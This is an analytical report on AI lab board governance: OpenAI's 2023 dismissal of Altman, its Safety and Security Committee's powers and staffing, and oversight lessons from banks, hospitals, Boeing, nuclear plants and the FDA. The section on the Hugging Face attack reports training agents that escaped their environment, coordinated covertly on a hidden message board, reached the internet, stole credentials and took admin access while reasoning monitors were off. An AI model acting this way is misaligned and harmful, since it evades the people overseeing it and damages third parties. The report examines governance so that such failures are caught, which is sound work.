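Three of the six who remained worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the majority of the board as independent, but this was true only once Altman and Brockman had left the board.

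Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. They said in a statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe what followed. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Saturday, under pressure from investors and staff, it reportedly wanted Altman back. On Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati and even Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors reinstated both men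 and resigned.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### What the directors say Altman kept from them

The board's reasons came out slowly, mostly through interviews and then through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In the deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the decision. One was the failure to appoint a safety expert. Another was that Altman had allegedly told a colleague that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied saying. Three concerned the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release, and the sixth was the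 launch of ChatGPT.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that is openly critical of Altman, adds further details. How the directors found things out is as revealing as what they found:

| Matter | What directors or executives say | How the board learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | Altman did not tell the board in advance | Social media |
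| OpenAI's startup investment fund | Altman did not disclose that he owned it | Other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund |
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Altman said the safety panel had approved all three | Toner found that it had approved only one |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a safety panel review | Murati's screenshots, which Sutskever passed on |

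A director discovered the problem by checking a claim in only one of these four cases. Directors learned of the others through luck or from a worried executive. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports an interview in which Toner said Altman had also given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked.

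Altman disputes this account. At the trial in May 2026 he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied or misled people, Altman did not agree with them, The Mendocino Voice reported. In 2024, Taylor and Summers said they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair response to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it does not address the complaint that the board should have heard about it first.

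The trial strengthened some of the allegations and weakened others. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony that Altman had misstated the legal department's view of the new model. Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. His 52-page memo to the outside directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked the lawyer in question for his account, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

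The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But those claims concerned OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Was it about safety?

The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

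The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents between December 2023 and March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved too fast to hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

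OpenAI never released the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Still, the summary partly vindicates the old board, which is a reason to take the summary seriously.

The finding that safety wasn't the cause seems to conflict with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involved safety reviews. They can both be right if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous but no longer believed what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its models. For a board meant to protect a lab's mission, that distrust is also a safety problem, because it would leave directors unable to recognise a dangerous model.

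David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging assumed facts, but the principle seems right.

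### Why the board could act

The board's small size helps explain why the dismissal happened. Mowshowitz counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, including Altman himself. On that count, the four votes that removed him would have lost on the full board. They won because three of his allies had left and nobody had replaced them. In this case, the loss of those allies mattered more than any advantage a board of six has in coordinating.

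IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that the company and the wider public were at the mercy of only four directors, who had barely explained themselves. That is a good argument for filling vacancies quickly, but the staff would probably have been just as angry with five directors.

Board independence seems to have worked as its advocates hope. All three outsiders voted to remove the chief executive of a very successful company, which is rarer than firing one after a bad year. But they also needed an insider, Sutskever, for the fourth vote and most of the written evidence. Sutskever was worried enough about leaks to send his memo as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about his conduct] disappear".

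The directors' knowledge of AI mattered less than one might expect. Toner presumably understood better than most people why the safety panel's approval mattered. But the disputed facts were simple, such as whether a review had taken place or who owned a fund. An accountant with access to the records could have checked them. The crisis therefore provides almost no evidence on whether technical experts are better at judging a model, because nobody on the board disputed a test result.

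### Why the decision did not hold

The board's lack of support among staff and investors is the most direct explanation for Altman's return. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all of the company's value lay in people who could leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made leaving easy. While Microsoft was preparing to hire them, Lightcap estimated in a text message that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure comes to about $36 million per employee, although a few people surely held much of it. Many staff were no doubt loyal to Altman for other reasons, but they also had a lot of money at stake.

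Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise, and that he was not worried about his own shares. He also recalled that when executives told the board that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. She could be right in principle, since a charity meant to benefit humanity has no duty to keep a dangerous company alive. But the staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, under a board with no such mission, so letting OpenAI collapse would have done little for safety.

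It is less clear whether more experienced directors could have kept the staff's support. Sutskever thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters". An experienced director might have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated, told Microsoft beforehand, and had an explanation ready for the staff. But WilmerHale's review took three months, and a secret inquiry that long could easily have leaked.

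The board's handling of Murati is harder to excuse. According to Mowshowitz, the directors were counting on her support but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman, even when they made her interim chief executive. They kept quiet partly to hide that much of their information had come from her. She then turned against them. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, her successor, Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

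Poor information had already led the directors to lose trust in Altman. It also left them with a case they could not make in public without exposing the executive who had supplied it. If they had obtained the safety panel's records themselves, they could have shown the staff a false statement next to the document that contradicted it. This evidence might not have outweighed $25 billion, but it would have been far more persuasive than an unexplained remark about candour.

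There is little evidence on how much time the directors spent on board work. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023, saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and did not think Toner always attended in person. These answers don't show how many hours they worked, but directors who knew few of the staff would have had fewer people to tell them about problems and few to defend them after the dismissal.

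All of these weaknesses were present at once, so a single case can't show how much each one contributed. It also can't show that a larger board of seasoned executives would have done better, because such a board might never have challenged Altman. The cases that become public also tend to be failures, because nobody testifies in court when a board privately persuades a chief executive to change course. The crisis does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to make a dismissal last.

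Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded more broadly in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One failure, made worse by avoidable mistakes, can't prove that. But the incentives were real, and OpenAI's staff and investors have even more money at stake today.

### Choosing the replacements

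Altman's supporters had some influence over who would oversee him next. In their letter, staff had asked for Taylor and Hurd, and Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, and recalled that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat. But the outgoing board asked Taylor and Summers to serve, and D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on.

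*3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reports criticism from board advisers. Greg Lau said the board needed people who really understood AI and the debate about where it was going. Patricia Lenkov thought that three members were too few and that the board lacked expertise in law, cybersecurity and governance. An opinion piece in The Information recommended appointing a computer scientist, a neuroscientist and a philosopher of mind. In a message OpenAI published, Taylor promised that the board's experience would range "from technology to safety to policy".

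The first additions, in March 2024, met only some of these criticisms. OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also regained his seat. The board now had more legal and corporate experience, but still no outside director who had done AI research. Seligman sat on three other public company boards, so most studies would count her as a busy director. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified at the trial that she had worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

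Paul Nakasone, who had cybersecurity experience, joined the board in June 2024. Zico Kolter became the first machine learning researcher among the outside directors that August, nine months after the crisis. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, almost three years after Altman's dismissal. Heath reports that Christiano was one of four safety experts OpenAI had considered in the months before the dismissal, when the directors could not agree on anyone.

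## Can a board safety committee do the technical work?

The OpenAI Foundation's board has delegated the job of examining each model to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Boards often have a few directors go through the details, sometimes with the power to decide, while the others rely on what they report. Delaware law protects directors who rely on a committee's report in good faith.

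Delegating the technical work to a committee puts the most knowledgeable directors closest to the evidence, but it also adds another summary between the testers and the full board and gives the other directors less reason to ask their own questions. Audit committees have the same weakness, but they have an outside auditor who reports to them and has already checked the accounts. A safety committee has no equivalent unless the lab arranges one.

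### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, soon after two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), the first directors on the committee were Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and one of their first tasks was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was therefore helping to review work he was responsible for as chief executive. None of the four had a research background in AI.

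After a 90-day review, the committee recommended becoming an independent board committee. Peters reported in September 2024 that it would have the authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter would chair it, and the other members would be D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it.

OpenAI could have reversed that change at any time. The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made this harder, because the foundation must now warn California before materially changing the committee's authority. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing powers. That seems accurate, but a power is stronger when a state can go to court to defend it than when it exists only in a company's own rules.

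### What it may see, demand and stop

The table sets out the main powers in the California Attorney General's agreement and in the Delaware terms that Delaware News published.

| Power | What the agreements provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| See board papers | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and gets the information its directors get, including anything extra on safety and security | Whether managers must report a problem to that board in the first place |
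| Use the company's staff and models | The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its employees, research and models, free of charge | Whether the committee can use this access without the foundation's board |
| Demand changes | The committee can require measures that reduce a risk | Who checks that the company has carried them out |
| Stop a release | The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds | Whether it can also stop training or use inside the lab |
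| Approve | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | Which actions count |

Management writes the risk thresholds, but the committee doesn't have to accept them when deciding whether to stop a release. If testers found that a model was just below a threshold and the committee thought the test was poor, it could still halt the release.

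The right to information is weaker. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, so he wouldn't learn of an incident this way if managers didn't tell those directors. The committee could still learn of it through the foundation's access to employees. If the company refused a request, the foundation's board would make the final decision about what the foundation reasonably needed. But nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, so the committee would have to persuade some of them that the company was being unreasonable.

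The agreements also rely on documents that OpenAI has not published, including a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's authority, and the contract containing the approval right. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the approval right as the most important change from OpenAI's original plan, but complained that the committee's powers were either under-defined or defined in private.

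It is unclear whether a release has to wait for the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, management makes the decision and the committee may review it. Kolter has testified about a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that in practice models do wait. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also describes the committee as having the final say on models such as Astra. The framework predates the restructuring, so it may be out of date.

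### Five members and no known staff

In November 2025, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, discussed the committee in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* described the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, though "volunteers" is slightly unfair, since OpenAI's outside directors received up to about $144,000 each in 2024. Whitmer thought the four were quite a good team, but said leaving the whole job to them would be "a big failure mode". He also worried that they might lack the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

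If Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the committee, Christiano is the fifth member. Christiano and Kolter are machine learning researchers who understand how models fail, and Nakasone knows cybersecurity. But D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also have votes on the company's board, so directors who are also responsible for the business outnumber the two researchers. All five must consider only the mission when acting as committee members.

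Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Unless OpenAI's committee has adopted stricter rules, three members could meet without Kolter or Christiano and clear a model with two votes.

OpenAI seems not to have given the committee any staff. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March, and those the group could identify worked on grants or general operations. When the foundation announced Christiano's appointment a few days after the update, it did not mention any staff for the committee. OpenAI could have assigned people without announcing it. Whitmer also helped produce the update, so it doesn't independently confirm his earlier criticism.

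Taylor's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit supports the same conclusion. When asked, he indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation doesn't need to run a research laboratory, but the committee needs people who can check the company's research, and Taylor's description suggests that it has few, if any.

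### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's hardest known test came in the summer of 2026, when, according to Not For Private Gain, models that OpenAI was training exploited their training environment and reached the internet without permission. By May 12, agents were using an improvised message board that staff noticed but did not understand. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

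On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server, which also wiped the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face that involved more than 17,000 actions. They ran code on its production servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

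OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. It also admitted that the programs it uses to monitor models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

The committee could have helped on June 27, when someone had to decide whether the test was safe to continue, and on July 7, when someone had to decide whether the repair was good enough to restart it. Both were safety decisions, but neither was about a release. If the committee has only the stop power spelled out in the agreements, it could have demanded better safeguards but perhaps not a halt to testing. If its approval right covers tests inside the lab, the company should have asked for its approval first.

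It's unclear whether the committee would have stopped the tests. Staff believed they had fixed the problem, and five part-time directors hearing the same explanation might well have agreed. A technical assistant who reported to the committee could have checked whether the monitors were on and whether an agent could still get out by another route. The first check alone would have shown that OpenAI was restarting dangerous tests without one of its main safeguards.

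OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack. That is a sensible role, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it received warnings in May or June, it would also be investigating its own response to them.

### What the committee is known to have done

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony provided some evidence that it had. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, and that on many other occasions its questions had held up a model while the committee waited for more data.

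This is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. It is harder to know how much resistance the committee could overcome, because Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long. A company might accept a week's delay without complaint but fight a six-month delay.

| Event | What is known about the committee's part | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases before May 2026 | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by its questions | Which models, for how long, and what changed |
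| The agents' escapes, May to July 2026 | Nothing before the attack | Whether anyone told the committee |
| The investigation | OpenAI said the committee would oversee it | What it asked for and concluded |
| Astra's release, September 2026 | It reportedly had the final say | What evidence it saw and whether it set conditions |
| The dismissal of three safety employees | They addressed a letter to it | Whether it replied or looked into the matter |

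In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan. OpenAI disputes this. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A safety committee should be able to insist on that even if it can't test a model itself. It only has to ask management for evidence that staff have kept each promise in the safety plan.

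Astra was a harder case. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had promised new safeguards, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not updated the framework to specify which safeguards a Critical model needed. The committee may have examined the new protections closely and found them adequate, but it hasn't published its reasons. OpenAI didn't reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

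Secrecy is partly justified, because an account of how the committee judged Astra's safeguards might help someone defeat them. But the committee could publish the date of each review, the number of delays and the conditions it set without revealing how any safeguard works. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge OpenAI, like other AI developers, by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little about his committee.

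Christiano went further in a November podcast interview, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft. Unsophisticated intruders, he said, had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He said that fixing the security would take months, perhaps a year.

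Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and admitted that few people shared his view. But the theft of algorithms is plainly a security matter, so it falls within the committee's remit. If he persuaded two colleagues, a majority of the committee would favor a pause. The committee might then find that it has no clear power to order one, since the agreements mention halting releases but not research.

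### The letter from three dismissed employees

Any committee that checks management's claims needs staff who will talk to it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine the incident.

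A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee and two other oversight groups that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking a story about Astra to the press and said they had followed company norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what models are thinking, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

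OpenAI gave a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct in how the three had handled information, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to their communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

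In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company agreed with their recommendations and shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

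Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three may have broken real rules, and OpenAI may still have enforced them in a way that frightened everyone else. The committee could find out much more easily, because the foundation can ask for access to the company's employees and the committee could request the evidence behind each dismissal. It should want to investigate, because Balesni says he had been discussing his work with board members at the time. If staff come to believe that such conversations are risky, they will tell the committee less, whether or not they are right.

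The loss could be large. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of telling the committee, independently of the others. The chance that it hears from at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the committee hears about the problem only 40% of the time. Employees who watch their colleagues leave with a security guard don't decide independently, so the real fall could be worse.

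### Safety committees in other industries

Other industries have used committees like this for much longer. Large American banks must have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. The bank's chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive, and so can raise concerns with the committee without going through management.

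Research on the financial crisis suggests that this second requirement is at least as important as the first. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, and found that those with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But the score combined measures of the committee, such as how often it met, with measures of the staff, such as the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive, while most of the usual measures of a good board made little difference.

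Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Its risk committee met 18 times that year, but frequent meetings couldn't make up for the vacancy.

The hospital evidence is more encouraging. Joanna Jiang and colleagues surveyed American hospital leaders and found that hospitals whose boards had a quality committee tended to monitor care in more ways and had lower death rates for six common conditions. The committees may not be the cause, because hospitals that already cared about quality may have been more likely to set one up. Hospital committees also have an advantage over a lab's, because deaths and infections can be counted and happen often enough to show whether care is getting worse, while a lab's committee is trying to prevent something that may never have happened before.

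Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes, and a Delaware court later let shareholders sue its directors partly for that reason. Boeing created one in August 2019, with a retired admiral as chair. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that secured it. An expert review for the US aviation regulator reported the following month that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.

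Boeing might have had more accidents without its safety committee, so one accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless. But after more than four years, the committee still had not made sure that factory workers felt able to report problems. OpenAI's committee could make the same mistake if it hears about safety culture only from executives.

American nuclear operators commonly use safety review boards that include experts from outside the plant. These experts can judge technical evidence much better than most directors, but they usually advise the operator's executives and can't shut down a reactor themselves. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had such a board when workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had left signs for years, but the board's expertise didn't help because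 nobody with the power to stop the plant had insisted on a proper inspection of the reactor head.

These cases are too different to show how much safer a committee would make an AI lab. Still, most of the failures happened where a committee existed. The bank's committee lacked a senior risk officer, Boeing's lacked honest reports from the factory, and Davis-Besse's lacked a timely inspection.

### What a committee needs

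Five members is a reasonable size for a safety committee because it leaves room for two people who understand model evaluation, one who knows security, one who knows biology and one who can run an investigation. OpenAI's committee covers most of these but has no specialist in biological weapons. Committee members should also be hard to remove. OpenAI's agreements protect the committee's authority and keep its chair off the company's board, but they don't prevent the foundation's directors from replacing a member they find inconvenient.

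A decision to clear a model should be valid only if experts took part in it. Requiring both Kolter and Christiano to be present would delay too many decisions, but requiring only one would make the committee depend on a single expert's view. If the committee had a third evaluation expert, it could require two of them to be present and would seldom have to wait.

Committee members can't do most of the technical work, but they can decide which claims need checking and have staff check them. Six full-time staff would provide about 12,000 hours a year, compared with 1,300 from five directors who each spend 260 hours on all their board duties. The staff could repeat a sample of tests, read the transcripts that the company's summary left out, try to escape a supposedly sealed environment, and track which past safety claims turned out to be true. At $2 million each, they would cost less than 0.01%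 of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

The committee should hire these people, set their pay and control their budget. OpenAI's agreement with California lets the foundation borrow employees from the company free of charge, which helps with answering questions. But borrowed employees would eventually return to working for managers whose claims they had challenged.

Independent staff could also become one more filter between the evidence and the directors. A committee can limit this risk by having two members examine the raw results behind the most important claim about each major model. Those members should also speak to the testers without managers in the room. If the company wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern with the committee, an independent lawyer should review the case first. The review wouldn't protect people who had leaked secrets, but it would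 give everyone else a reason to believe they could safely speak to a director.

The stop power works best if releases have to wait for the committee's approval. Suppose that, for a dangerous model, the committee has a 70% chance of receiving the crucial evidence in time, an 80% chance of understanding it, and an 80% chance of being willing to act. If the model goes out unless the committee objects, it is stopped only when all three things happen:

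0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the time. If nothing goes out until the committee has the evidence and approves, late evidence delays the release instead of letting it through, and the committee has a 64% chance of stopping the model once it arrives. The rule also changes management's incentives. Under a veto, managers gain time by being slow to share bad news, but under an approval rule they lose it.

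This advantage disappears if the committee approves whatever it receives. The members therefore need to agree beforehand what evidence they require, and the company should delay a release if any of it is missing. This would sometimes delay safe models, and the company would lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors that have no such committee. Losing that lead could also make AI development less safe if the competitors are more reckless.

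Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had not yet been released. Five part-time directors can't approve every training and testing run either, and an escaped agent could do damage before they met. A better rule would require staff to stop a run automatically when an agent gets out of its environment, and to restart it only after two of the committee's experts agree that the repair works. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed those experts' agreement to resume testing on July 7.

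## Do advisory committees and outside assessors help?

A lab that can't find enough expert directors, or doesn't want to hire staff for its safety committee, can turn to outside experts. It can set up an advisory committee, whose advice does not bind the company, or invite an assessor to test its models and safeguards. Both can draw on specialists who would not take a board seat.

How much advisory committees and outside assessors help a board depends on whom they advise, who appoints them, what they may see, and whether anyone has to publish or answer their advice. An expert could be very useful to directors who choose the expert themselves, share raw test results and require management to reply in writing. Even good advice doesn't help the directors if the expert sees only a slide deck and reports privately to the product team.

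### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a board into five choices. In the paper, "ethics board" means any group meant to promote a company's ethical behaviour, including committees of employees.

| Choice | Main options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases, help with or review risk assessments, interpret the company's principles, hear from whistleblowers | How much expertise and time the members need |
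| Legal structure | A separate body under contract, or a group of employees | Outsiders are more independent, but employees find out more |
| Membership | The company appoints everyone, or members choose their successors; work ranges from an hour or two a week to full time | Whether the company can steer the group, and how deeply members can study a case |
| Decisions | Advice only, or decisions that bind the company | Whether the company can ignore the group |
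| Resources | Pay, staff and budget | Whether members can do the work without depending on management |

Even if an outside ethics board's decisions are binding by contract, the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks the contract is having to pay for the breach. Seemingly minor details of procedure also matter. For example, a group that can meet only when the company calls a meeting can't respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to handle alone.

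Schuett and colleagues recommend that a group advising directors have a direct channel to the board, ideally to a risk committee. They add that the directors themselves need expertise in risk and must be willing to act. They also warn that a company's other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect an ethics board to do it. Directors could become complacent in the same way. The framework lists options, but there were too few ethics boards in 2023 to test which ones work.

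### Google, Axon and OpenAI

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It had eight members and planned to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against two controversial appointments, another member resigned in protest, and Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it. The case shows how badly a company can choose advisers, but because the council never met, we can't tell whether their advice would have helped. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a separate committee make the first appointments, with enough time to vet candidates.

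Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board for three years, and the board influenced a product. In 2019 it published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed not to sell it. The board had only two official meetings a year, but its members also had contact with the company in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting.

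In June 2022, soon after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers that could be used in schools. It had not consulted its ethics board about using them there, and a majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited trial with police. Nine of the 11 members resigned. The public uproar helped persuade Axon to pause the project, but the company lost most of the people who had been checking its ideas. In December 2025, when that board no longer existed, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The technology had improved since 2019, but the advisers had no lasting power to make Axon justify its use to them again.

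OpenAI's best-known advisory group covers a narrower subject. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the group, whose members specialize in psychology, psychiatry, child development and how people use computers. They advise the company, which "remain[s] responsible" for its decisions. Before the council formally began, some of its members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first for ChatGPT and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

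That advice may well have made the product better. But the council works with OpenAI's staff, and its members were not chosen to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. It would be a mistake to count them as the board's experts on that question.

In April 2025, OpenAI also appointed a commission of community and health leaders to advise its nonprofit's board on charitable work. The commission published its report that July, and OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund for nonprofits. Published advice is harder to ignore, but a board can accept advice to give away money much more easily than advice to delay a model.

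### Advice that regulators and drug makers follow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs. The agency picks the members, checks them for conflicts of interest and isn't bound by their votes. Even so, Daval and colleagues (2023) found that its actions matched 88% of 298 committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees favoured and declined to approve 67% of those they opposed.

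These figures overstate the committees' influence. The agency and its advisers often agree simply because the evidence is clear, and the agency writes the questions and presents its own analysis at the meeting. It went against one in three negative votes on new drugs, a kind of disagreement that raises safety concerns. The agency also chooses how often to consult the committees, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

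But the FDA faces consequences when it overrules a committee, because the process is public. The agency normally publishes the company's briefing papers alongside its own, members of the public can speak, and anyone can see how each expert voted. In November 2020, a committee voted on whether a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab provided primary evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. Three committee members resigned, Congress investigated, and Medicare restricted coverage. One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

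Data monitoring boards influence clinical trials without publicity. In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the drug company knows which patients are getting the drug. The board, a small group of independent clinicians and statisticians, reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The company usually appoints and pays the members, and it formally decides whether to stop.

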